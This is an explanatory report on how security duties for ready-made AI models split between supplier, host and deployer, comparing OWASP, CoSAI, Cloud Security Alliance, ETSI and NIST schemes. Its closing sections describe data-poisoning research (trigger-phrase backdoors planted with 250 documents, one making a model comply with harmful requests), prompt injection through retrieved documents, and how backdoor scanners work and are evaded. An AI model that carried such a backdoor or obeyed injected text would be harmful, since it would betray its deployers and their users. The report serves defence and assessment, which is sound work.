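# Dividing security responsibilities between the supplier and the deployer of a ready-made AI model

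## Ready-made models, the parties involved and the ways of hosting

A ready-made model is an AI model that an organisation uses without having trained it. The organisation may send requests through an application programming interface (API) to a model on another company's machines, or it may download the model and run it. In both cases another company chose the training data, trained the model and judged it fit for release. An organisation that builds such a model into a product therefore depends on that company for part of its security and has to provide the rest itself, and the division between the two is often unclear.

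Cost is the main reason for accepting this dependence. Training a large general-purpose model can cost millions of dollars and takes deep expertise and vast amounts of data, according to *AI Security Overview* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit. Even a company that wants its own model may start from someone else's. Harvey sells AI software to law firms, and its gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026 because of the cost of AI models. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on top of Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the company Moonshot, as Constantin reported in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (2026).

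The supplier is the organisation that trained the model and released it, or sells access to it. The deployer is the organisation that builds the model into an application and puts it to use. The host runs the machines and software on which the model answers requests, and may be the supplier, the deployer or a third company. Harvey's case is mixed, since a company that trains a ready-made model further is also responsible, according to OWASP, for the added training data, the testing and the release decision for the version it produces.

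### The parts of an AI application

An AI application contains much more than the model. Suppose an employee asks her company's HR assistant how much parental leave she has left.

The application first checks the employee's user account to establish who she is and which records she may see. It then looks for text relevant to her question. Many such assistants have an index of company documents. To build it, software cuts the documents into passages in advance and computes a list of numbers that represents the meaning of each passage. The application selects the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. These passages are the retrieved documents, and engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation. The application combines them with the question and the system prompt, a standing text in which the deployer sets out what the assistant is for and how it should behave,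 and sends everything to the model as one input.

That input goes to the serving software, which loads the model's weights and answers requests with them. The weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training. Downloadable models have from less than 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion of them, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). The weights are an inert file until the serving software uses them to compute an answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the answer needs information that the input does not contain, such as the employee's leave balance, the model can call a tool, which is a function the deployer has connected for tasks such as querying a database, sending an email or filing a form.

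Filters, classifiers, account checks and monitoring are safeguards around the model. They act on requests and answers as they pass and are not part of the weights. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

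OWASP warns that a finding about a model's security does not automatically hold for the application around it. A model that resists manipulation well can still be connected to a tool that deletes records for anyone who asks. Combining the parts creates a further weakness, because the model receives the system prompt, the question and the retrieved passages as one run of text, so a passage that the engineers meant only as information can work as an instruction.

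### Who can run which model

Whether a deployer can choose the host depends mostly on whether the supplier has published the model's weights. Others can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, while the supplier of a closed model keeps the weights to itself.

| Arrangement | Who runs the serving software | Closed models | Open-weight models | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's API | The supplier | Yes | Yes, where the supplier also sells access | Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic |
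| Self-hosting | The deployer, on its own or rented machines | Not normally | Yes | DeepSeek V4 on a company's own servers |
| Third company's service | The third company | Only by agreement with the supplier | Yes, within the licence | DeepSeek V4-Pro from Fireworks AI |

Under the first arrangement, the deployer never has a copy of the model and pays by use. Anthropic, for example, charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. Suppliers of open-weight models often sell access the same way. DeepSeek, a Chinese supplier whose models anyone can download, also has a price list.

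A self-hosted model is one that the deployer runs from downloaded weights, either on its own machines or on rented cloud machines that it administers. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, names DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5 among the models that are free to download. Deployers usually get such models from Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models by Gillin's figure. Privacy is a common reason to self-host. Falconer (2026) points out in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* that hospitals, law firms and banks often cannot send their data to an outside API, though he works for Confluent, a software vendor, and writes with that interest.

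Self-hosting can now support some of the largest models, though OWASP's guide still describes it as unable to. Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026, according to the investor Tunguz (2026), and few models of known size are larger. The deployer is now limited by hardware. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3 alone take up 2.8 terabytes, and the serving software has to keep them in fast memory. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports how much capability deployers lose with less hardware, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests. A deployer with one server loses ten points against the top score, and a deployer with a single graphics processor loses twenty-three.

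In the third arrangement, the deployer does not need that hardware. Fireworks AI, for example, runs open-weight models for paying customers, including DeepSeek V4-Pro (Activant Capital, *Inference is Accelerating*, 2026). Third companies can also offer closed models, but only if the supplier agrees. Microsoft (2026) added Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to its Foundry service on 9 November, the day Anthropic released them. A model's listing in a cloud company's catalogue does not show whose machines run it, so the deployer has to ask. An API-hosted model is one that the supplier or a third company runs and that the deployer reaches over a network.

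A deployer who self-hosts an "open" model has complete control of the file but may know very little about how the model was made. Mozilla compared sixteen notable open-weight releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source and found that none included the information about training data that the definition requires. Gillin adds that suppliers may also withhold the source code and training methods, and that some licences restrict commercial use.

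### Shared responsibility, from cloud computing to AI

The idea of dividing security between a provider and its customer comes from cloud computing, where the split depends on how much the customer rents. In Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, an organisation with its own data centre is responsible for everything from door locks to data encryption. A customer that rents infrastructure leaves the building, computers and physical network to the provider, but still manages operating systems, network controls, applications and data. On the platform tier, the provider also manages the operating systems, and the customer brings its applications and data. On the software tier, which includes Microsoft 365, the provider manages everything except data, devices, accounts and identities, which remain the customer's responsibility on every tier.

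Microsoft applies the same thinking in a short passage on AI services. It secures the infrastructure, model hosting and platform safeguards, while the customer remains accountable for how it applies the AI, including protecting sensitive data and reducing prompt injection. There are more detailed schemes, including the one that the Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* belong to.

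However, the cloud model of shared responsibility does not fit AI exactly. A company that moves its email from a cloud service back to its own data centre takes over all the work of securing it. If a company moves from an API to a downloaded model, it takes over the machines and the serving software, but it still cannot inspect training data that the supplier never released. Training and hosting therefore need separate terms.

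A control is a measure that lowers a security risk. Development-time controls apply while the model is being trained and prepared for release. They include vetting the training data and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Runtime controls apply while the model or the application is in operation. They include limiting how many requests one account may send and withholding from the assistant any tool that can delete records.

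The party responsible for a control carries it out, and the accountable party answers for the result. These may be different organisations. For example, if a bank's chatbot runs on a hosting company's service that filters requests, the hosting company is responsible for the filter, but the bank is accountable to its customers when a harmful answer gets through. In such cases, OWASP advises a deployer who cannot apply a control to make it a requirement on the supplier and check the evidence the supplier provides.

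### The main threats

OWASP sorts threats to AI systems by whether the attacker gets in during development, through the running model's input, or by some other route into the running system.

Poisoning happens mainly during development. An attacker alters the training data or the weights so that the model misbehaves, perhaps only when a particular phrase appears in its input. The deployer can acquire a poisoned model by downloading it, and an attacker who breaks into a running system can also alter the weights there.

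Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it directly or hide it in a document, email or web page that the model will later read. An attacker who hides the text does not need an account on the system. OWASP recommends assuming that some injections will succeed despite training and filtering, and limiting the damage they can do.

Input leakage is the exposure of what users and applications send to the model, which may include contracts, medical notes or source code. An outside host has to receive this material in readable form for the model to process it, and copies may remain in logs.

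Attackers can steal a model's weights by breaking into the systems of the supplier or whoever hosts the model. They can also approximate a model without a break-in, by sending it many requests and training an imitation on the answers. Besides causing commercial loss, a stolen copy lets attackers test their inputs unobserved. Anyone can test inputs this way on an open-weight model from the day it is released.

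Resource exhaustion means flooding the model with requests, or sending requests that take unusually heavy computation to answer, until the service slows down or stops. If the deployer pays by the token, the attack can also run up its bill.

### Several models in one product

Many organisations use more than one model or arrangement, which makes security responsibilities harder to divide. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData worked with Mozilla to survey 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* also reports that 63% of developers using closed models run them in production, compared with 51% of those using open models. Developers blamed deployment, scaling and maintenance far more than model quality, and a hosted API removes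 much of that work.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of large companies by the venture-capital firm a16z, found that 78% used OpenAI's models in production, directly or through cloud companies, and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both.

The balance between open and closed models has also shifted quickly, at least by one measure. Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from applications to models from many suppliers. Open-weight models handled 7% of its tokens in December 2025, according to Gillin, and 29% in June 2026, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). The share was 56% in August, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported in October that it had passed 70%. These figures cover text processed on a single gateway, and a few heavy users of cheap models can change them substantially. In August, open-weight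 models accounted for only 14% of spending on the gateway, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). Kulp, who interviewed technology executives that month, found open-weight models still far from the norm in large companies outside highly regulated industries. His interviewees described experiments, often as part of a plan to use several models. The software company SmartBear, for example, was working out whether to send some of its prompts to an open-weight model and leave the rest where they were.

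Routing software chooses a model for each request. Mills (2026) argues in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* that this turns models into interchangeable commodities. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, the contrast between a closed model behind an API and an open one in the company's data centre is becoming less useful, because a deployer can now rent an open-weight model as a managed service. The consequence for security is that two requests sent by the same user a minute apart may go to different suppliers and hosts.

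A single request can involve models run under different arrangements. OWASP describes a product that handles one request using a hosted general-purpose model, a self-hosted classifier and an embedding model that the company has fine-tuned (embedding models compute the lists of numbers for a document index). Calling that product "API-hosted" would be wrong for the classifier and might be wrong for the embedding model, so OWASP advises organisations to record responsibilities for each component separately.

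## How to assign each control to a party

To assign controls, a deployer first lists the product's components. For the HR assistant, these would include the main model, the serving software, the embedding model, the document index, the system prompt, the tool that looks up leave balances and the code that connects them. For each component, the deployer then asks who trains it, who runs it and who builds on it. Not every question applies to every component (a system prompt isn't trained, for example), but the answers show which threats to consider and who can counter them.

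### Selecting threats and naming owners

In OWASP's procedure, some threats depend on who trained the model. If a supplier trained it, the deployer may have acquired a poisoned model. The deployer's main defences are to choose a trustworthy supplier and verify that the model is authentic. A deployer that trains or fine-tunes a model also has to protect its own training data and engineering environment.

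Whoever runs the model has to prevent tampering while it is in operation. A deployer that hosts the model itself must stop attackers from altering the weights it has loaded. A deployer that uses a supplier's API has to pick a supplier it trusts to do this, much as it would with any other online software.

The application creates further threats regardless of where the model runs. Attackers may manipulate the retrieved documents or the system prompt, and this material can leak if the deployer keeps it in a database. Text from outsiders, such as a job applicant's CV, may contain hidden instructions. Answers that the application displays on a web page may contain malicious scripts. OWASP puts resource exhaustion on every list, though a supplier that runs the model may already have measures against it.

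The deployer can then ignore threats that could do it no real harm. OWASP gives the example of an agent (a model that takes actions through tools) whose owner worries only about leaks of company data. Hidden instructions could manipulate the agent, but if it cannot send data to an attacker, the threat is theoretical and needs no treatment. Similarly, nobody has to stop attackers from reconstructing training data that is not sensitive.

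For each remaining threat, the deployer names the responsible party. OWASP's default is the organisation that builds and deploys the system, so the deployer is responsible for any threat not assigned to another party. In OWASP's process, the deployer selects controls after this step, and only for the threats it is responsible for.

However, one party often cannot address a whole threat alone. To reduce input leakage, for example, the deployer can remove names from a question before sending it, and the host can delete its logs quickly and restrict who reads them. If the matrix lists a single owner for "input leakage", one of these measures may have no owner. It is safer to choose the controls first and then name an owner for each. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends roughly this order (define the scope, select controls, assign ownership), according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security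 AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*.

The deployer also has to check the work of outside owners, for example through regular audits. If a supplier will not explain how it handles a risk, OWASP says the deployer can accept the risk, add its own protection or avoid the supplier. OWASP also warns that a supplier is responsible for poisoned, confidential or copyrighted material in its training data, but "not accountable per se". This means that keeping such material out was the supplier's job, but the deployer has to check the licence, warranties and contract to see whether the supplier is accountable for a failure.

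### The four groups of controls

Both the supplier and the deployer can have security work during development and at runtime. A supplier that sells access through an API also runs the model, so it has runtime work. The deployer has development work because it builds its own application and decides, for instance, whether the HR assistant can change records or only read them. The common shorthand that the supplier secures development and the deployer secures runtime is therefore wrong. Controls fall into four groups, depending on whether they apply during development or at runtime and whether they protect the model or the application.

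| | Before release | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Vetting training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, securing the training machines. *Owner: whoever trains the model* | Restricting access to the model, protecting loaded weights, limiting requests, filtering traffic, securing logs. *Owner: the host* |
| **Application** | Choosing tools and their permissions, writing the system prompt, selecting documents for the index, testing the whole product. *Owner: the deployer* | Checking each user's rights, asking a person to approve actions, cleaning answers before display, logging what users do. *Owner: the deployer* |

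The owner of each control follows from the principle in Microsoft's guidance on AI that security responsibilities generally lie with whoever performs the task. A party can perform a task only if it has access to what the control acts on. For example, vetting training data requires access to that data, which few suppliers release. Deleting a log requires access to the machine that stores it, and checking whether an employee may read a file requires access to the company's user accounts.

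Suppose a deployer changes only the host. The supplier still holds the training data, and the deployer still holds the user accounts and application code. The new host takes over the serving software, the loaded weights and the logs, along with the runtime controls around the model. The other three groups of controls stay where they were. The change determines who does the work, but accountability for the result depends on contracts and law, and may not change.

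OWASP's list of eleven runtime security controls covers both the model and the application. Eight protect the running model or the traffic to and from it, for example by controlling access to the model and keeping its weights confidential. The other three belong to the application: encoding the model's output so that a browser does not run it as code, keeping retrieved material confidential, and protecting that material from tampering. A deployer that left all runtime security to its API supplier would therefore leave its document index unprotected.

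Self-hosting gives the deployer some extra options before release. OWASP notes that a deployer with the weights and enough expertise can treat a model after training to reduce the effects of poisoning, which is not possible through an ordinary API. This supplements the supplier's vetting of the data but cannot replace it.

### Borderline cases

Output filters are harder to assign because the term covers several mechanisms. The supplier may train the model to refuse some requests, and this training comes with the weights. A classifier in the hosting service may block an answer, but a deployer that downloads the weights does not get that classifier. The deployer's own code may also check an answer before displaying it, perhaps to remove a link that would send data to an outside server. Only responsibility for the hosting service's classifier depends on who hosts the model. The case of Claude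 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 shows that this classifier can matter a great deal.

Some hosts let customers configure their filters, a possibility that Microsoft mentions for security controls in general. The host then operates the filter, and the deployer chooses how strict it is. The responsibility matrix needs a separate line for each task, because the host can run the filter correctly even when the deployer has set it too low to be useful.

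Both the host and the deployer need to limit requests. The host limits what each customer account can send, which protects its machines and makes the model harder to copy. But the host may see all of the deployer's users as a single customer, so one abusive user could use up the allowance for everyone. Only the deployer can prevent this, by limiting each user.

Fine-tuning a hosted model is the most difficult case. Suppose a deployer uploads several thousand of its support conversations, and the supplier's service uses them to fine-tune a model that the supplier continues to run. The published advice conflicts:

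- An article from RSA Conference, which organises security events, gives the security of fine-tuning to the model provider.
- The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an open project under the standards body OASIS. In CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), the model provider is accountable for fine-tuning and the application developer is responsible for it.
- Under ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard numbered EN 304 223, anyone who adapts a model is a "Developer". The deployer would therefore have to meet the requirements for Developers.

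These answers are easier to reconcile once fine-tuning is split into separate controls. The deployer chose the conversations and is best placed to know whether someone has tampered with them or they contain card numbers. The supplier trained the original model. In this case the supplier also has to protect the machines that do the fine-tuning, but a deployer that used its own machines would have to protect them itself.

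This last control is an exception to the rule about hosting because it is a development-time control but still depends on who runs the machines. The rule holds only if the deployer asks separately who runs the training and who runs the finished model. For example, a deployer might fine-tune a model in its own data centre and then pay another company to host the result. ETSI's standard requires Developers to have dedicated environments for tuning models. A deployer that uses a fine-tuning service cannot build such an environment, so it has to include the requirement in its contract.

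Security updates also involve two parties. If a model must be retrained to fix a weakness, the supplier usually does it, and ETSI requires Developers to provide updates where possible, but someone else may have to install them. A supplier that hosts the model can replace it for everyone, perhaps before a deployer has tested the new version, so ETSI recommends that Developers offer previews and versioned APIs. On a self-hosted system, the old weights remain in use until the deployer replaces them. Checking that a file is authentic also requires both parties to act. ETSI requires Developers to publish cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file) for the model components they pass on, but these give no protection unless the party loading the weights checks the files against them.

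Finally, separate companies can host parts of the application. For example, a deployer may rent its document index from a database company, which then has to keep the index secure. OWASP advises treating such a company as another supplier. It also warns that these indexes rarely enforce the permissions of the systems the documents came from, so the deployer still has to keep an employee who asks about parental leave from receiving a passage from a colleague's file. These responsibilities don't depend on who hosts the model, so the question of who runs a component has to be asked about every component on the list.

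### The published schemes

Several organisations have published schemes for dividing responsibility. The schemes use different units, from broad layers to individual requirements, and none matches the four groups exactly.

Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers. The AI platform provides the model, the AI application is the product built on it, and AI usage covers how people use the product, including user accounts, devices and staff training. The platform layer includes the training data and weights, as well as the infrastructure that runs the model. Grouping these together makes little difference to customers of Microsoft's own services, who control neither. But a company that downloads a model takes over the infrastructure without the training data, so responsibility for the platform layer is split between that company and the supplier.

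Microsoft and CoSAI both divide responsibilities differently for the software, platform and infrastructure tiers of cloud computing. Moving between these tiers can change both who hosts the model and who builds the application. A company that moves from rented infrastructure to a managed AI platform hands over hosting the model. If it then moves to a finished product such as Microsoft's Copilot, it also hands over building the application, so some application controls move too. Microsoft, which sells finished products, recommends that customers start with them because they leave customers the least to secure.

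CoSAI extends the three layers to five: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Its governing board approved the framework on 26 May 2026. CoSAI also defines eight "personas", or types of party. Unlike Microsoft's platform layer, they separate the model provider, which trains the model, from the parties that serve it and supply the infrastructure. One organisation can have several personas. For example, an internal infrastructure team counts as a platform provider.

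The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) is more detailed, a spreadsheet of controls with a column for ownership. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* reports that in version 1.0 some controls belonged to a single party, such as the model provider, and others were shared. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, gives the current total as 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243. One domain, with 13 controls, covers model security. The total is high because the matrix includes the Alliance's existing controls for cloud computing. OWASP, by comparison, has a little over 50 controls and refers readers elsewhere for details of conventional security.

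The Alliance defines five roles. The model provider trains and distributes models, and the cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure. The orchestrated service provider offers platforms that integrate and govern models. The application provider builds products for end users, and the AI customer uses AI services, platforms or applications.

An organisation's role strongly affects what a control requires of it. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), providers hire qualified outside assessors at least once a year, and customers review the results. When an audit finds a fault, the provider plans a correction, and the customer checks that it deals with the customer's own risks. A company that builds an assistant on someone else's model is both a customer and an application provider. If it thinks of itself only as a customer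 and reads only the customer volume, it will miss the guidance for application providers.

ETSI's standard groups its requirements under thirteen principles. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard assigns most of the duties to three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, System Operators deploy and maintain it, and Data Custodians control the permissions and integrity of its data. Eleven of the thirteen principles apply mainly to two or more roles, so the individual provisions divide the work. For example, Developers must document where public training data came from, and System Operators must log system and user actions.

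Under the ETSI standard, a typical deployer is both a Developer and a System Operator, because building an application creates an AI system. "Developer" is therefore not a synonym for "supplier". For example, ETSI recommends that Developers record changes to system prompts, which the deployer usually writes. The standard is less clear about third companies that host a model. ETSI requires a Developer that offers an API to protect it against attack, for instance by limiting how often customers can query the model. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model unchanged has not created or adapted that model, so the requirement covers the company only if its service counts as a system it has created.

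ETSI acknowledges that some of its provisions for Developers apply less to open-source models, so the supplier of such a model may not have met them. The standard then gives more responsibility to the System Operator, which must justify in writing any use of a poorly documented or secured model, assess the risk and have controls to reduce it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not yet have a comparable scheme. It is preparing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of AI system. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline for overlays on predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and planned to issue a full draft by the end of June. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still included only a concept paper and the January outline. NIST renamed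 the project that day because an executive order now requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

A deployer of a large language model will have to wait longer, because the generative AI overlay comes after the predictive one. It will cover models hosted in-house or by a third party, according to DHInsights. The January outline also puts both kinds of hosting in the same use cases, with space under each control to explain the differences. For some controls on developers, such as analysing threats and vulnerabilities, NIST assumes that the methods are the same whether the organisation or an outside vendor trains the model. Deployers will often be unable to confirm this. Responsibility for handling incidents is also unsettled among model developers, deployers and users, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin,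 leaves clarifying it to future work.

| Scheme | What it assigns | Main parties | Effect of hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Threats, then controls | Deployer, supplier, host | A separate question in the procedure |
| Microsoft | Three layers | Provider, customer | Split varies by cloud tier |
| CoSAI | Five layers and their components | Eight personas | Varies in some tables and not in others |
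| Cloud Security Alliance | 247 controls | Five roles | Depends on the roles an organisation has |
| ETSI | Provisions under 13 principles | Three main roles | Depends on the roles an organisation has |

### Where the schemes disagree

CoSAI's central principle is that every activity should have exactly one accountable party, so that suppliers, cloud companies and application teams don't blame one another after an incident. But CoSAI does not keep to the principle in its own tables.

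One of the tables covers the five layers for four ways of buying AI, from a finished application to rented infrastructure, with separate entries for customer and provider. Eleven of the twenty customer entries are "shared". All twenty provider entries are "provider-managed", so they don't show how the provider's work changes from one way of buying to another. The entries for rented infrastructure, where the customer runs the model itself, are the strangest. Every layer there is labeled "customer-owned", which CoSAI defines as full accountability for the customer with no default controls from the provider. Every layer is also labeled "provider-managed", which means that the provider owns and operates it.

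The appendix removes part of the contradiction by listing tasks. In the platform layer on rented infrastructure, the customer looks after the operating system, serving software, guardrails and monitoring, while the provider looks after the computers, storage and network. Two parties can therefore share a layer and still have one accountable party for each task. But dividing tasks does not explain every case of shared accountability. When agents act with little or no human supervision, CoSAI makes the agent platform's provider and the application developer jointly accountable for what the agents do. It also names two accountable parties for three of the five layers in its list of evidence.

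CoSAI's treatment of training data conflicts with the rule about hosting. CoSAI lists full accountability for training-data governance and model behaviour among the risks of running a model on rented infrastructure. This is reasonable for a company that trained its own model, but CoSAI's examples also include companies that deploy open models such as Llama and Mistral, and these companies cannot vet data they have never seen. Elsewhere in the framework, CoSAI assigns that work to the model provider. Holding the deployer accountable for the model's behaviour is easier to defend, since the deployer may well have to answer to its customers for it.

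The component tables have the opposite problem, since they do not vary with hosting. This does no harm in some rows. For example, CoSAI makes the platform provider accountable for computing infrastructure, and a self-hosting company becomes its own platform provider. But CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for content filtering, and a supplier whose model runs on someone else's machines cannot see the requests or answers, so it cannot filter them. CoSAI defines a model-serving persona whose duties include validating inputs and monitoring outputs, but the component tables have no column for it.

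CoSAI's table of prompts takes hosting into account. The customer is accountable for retrieved documents when it rents only infrastructure, and shares that accountability on a managed platform. But the table assigns "built-in guardrails" to the model provider in every column. This is correct if the term means refusals trained into the weights. If it means text that the supplier's service adds to each request, a company that downloads the model does not receive that text and has to write its own.

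OWASP starts from the opposite position to CoSAI. If another company hosts a component, OWASP's guide makes that company and the deployer share responsibility for all controls against the relevant threats. The guide also tells the deployer to settle the division with the host in a responsibility matrix, so it makes more sense to treat "shared" as the starting point for that negotiation than to apply it literally to every control. For example, one control against prompt injection is to give the model as few permissions as possible, but a company that hosts only the model can't control whether the deployer's assistant can delete records.

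The two approaches are compatible if the deployer keeps dividing a shared control until each part has one owner. To keep the HR assistant's questions confidential, the deployer would decide what the application sends, and the host would secure the logs. Each would maintain its own end of the encrypted connection. If a shared part cannot be divided further, as with CoSAI's highly autonomous agents, the matrix should at least name who makes the final decision.

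Even a matrix that names one party for each control does not settle who pays when something goes wrong. CoSAI leaves liability and remedies to contracts, regulation and an organisation's own policies. It cites the case of an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted its policy on bereavement fares.

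## Checking what the supplier did before release

Only the supplier can vet the training data, secure the training machines, and train the model to refuse harmful requests and resist injected instructions. The supplier also tests the model against attacks before release, documents it, and signs the weights. The supplier is responsible for these controls no matter who hosts the model, so the deployer's task is to check them.

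A deployer with only API access can send inputs and read answers. A deployer with the weights can also scan the files, record the model's internal calculations and run tests without a host's filters. A deployer that rents an open-weight model from a host can download the published weights and test them, but this does not prove that the host runs the same file. Neither kind of access reveals the training data or the training machines.

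| Supplier's control | What API access lets a deployer check | What the weights add | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting training data | Very little | Scans for some kinds of backdoor | What the data contained and how the supplier screened it |
| Securing the training environment | Nothing | A malware scan of the files | Who could alter the data, code and weights |
| Training the model to refuse | How often the model and the host's filters together refuse | How often the model alone refuses, and how easily retraining removes this | Behaviour on requests that nobody tried |
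| Training the model to resist injection | How often attacks succeed in the deployer's own application | Unlimited attempts, including attacks tailored to the weights | Resistance to attacks not yet invented |
| Adversarial testing | Whether published results hold for the hosted service | Whether they hold for the bare model | Tests that the supplier ran but did not publish |
| Documentation | Whether claims about behaviour are true | Whether claims about size and design are true | Claims about training |
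| Signing the weights | Nothing, since the deployer never receives the file | Whether the file is the one the supplier signed | That the supplier signed a sound model |

A signature shows only where a file came from, so a supplier that unknowingly trained on poisoned data would still sign the model. A malware scan is also limited. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can put malicious code in a model file, where a scan may find it, or train harmful behaviour into the weights, where there is no code to find. The deployer's best evidence about the training environment is usually an outside assessor's report.

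### How few documents can poison a model

Poisoned training data can plant a backdoor, which stays dormant until its trigger appears in the input. Suppliers train large models on text from the public web, which anyone can add to. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make poisoning harder as training sets grew.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, contradicts this assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The goal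 was a model that would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

The attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, by more than 50. With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data, a share assumed in earlier work, would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

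This makes spot checks a poor way to vet training data. Staff who read a random 0.1% of the documents would have about a 22% chance of seeing even one of the 250, and would still have to recognise it. The supplier therefore needs software that screens the whole collection. A deployer cannot confirm that the supplier did this or that it worked.

It is less clear whether the result holds for today's largest models, such as Kimi K3, which has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. The backdoor also produced only gibberish, a fairly harmless behaviour that the researchers chose because they could measure it during training. However, they planted a more dangerous backdoor by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more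 than their share of the data. In another test, the backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it. A supplier's later training may therefore remove some backdoors by accident, but the rate of weakening varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples, and they could not explain why.

Some suppliers also have a motive to keep their sources secret. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models, in breach of the terms of use, to train their own. If the accusation is correct, a deployer is unlikely to get a full list of training sources by asking these companies.

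### Searching the weights for a backdoor

A deployer that cannot inspect the training data can look for signs of poisoning in the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft's researchers built to detect backdoors. The deployer needs the model files to run it, but does not need to know the trigger, which is the input that activates the backdoor. The scanner works because poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor.

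The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and has it continue the text under 510 different settings. Many of the continuations resemble training examples, often with the trigger included. The scanner then picks out the fragments that recur most often and places each one in front of several ordinary questions. It scores each fragment by how much attention the model gives it while processing the question, how varied the possible answers are, and how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. A real trigger tends to lower all three. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring fragments substantially changes the model's behaviour.

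Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a backdoor scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed hostile phrase. The scanner detected 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In six further models, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

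The last step, confirming a trigger, also requires some idea of what the backdoor does. The researchers compared answers for similarity when the backdoor produced a fixed phrase, and ran a code analyser when it produced insecure code. A deployer worried about a trigger that makes its HR assistant disclose salaries would have to design another test.

A larger difference from the experiment with 250 documents is that Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. Their models leaked the poisoned examples readily, but a few hundred documents scattered through the original training data might leave a fainter trace. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detection methods, cites earlier evidence that detection depends heavily on how intensively the attacker poisoned the model.

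Other researchers have found cases that defeat such methods:

- The trigger may be a topic or a tone instead of a phrase. The researchers behind *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) built a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. They let the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, to test the premise of Microsoft's scanner, and only one was related to the backdoor.
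- The attacker may know the detection method. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone, without running the model, in 14 of 14 small models. When the attacker adapted the training to the method, the result fell to 0 of 16.
- A search may find something else. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares several techniques on a benchmark that includes a backdoor built to evade detection. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor, and the search was more likely to turn up jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's refusals without any poisoning.

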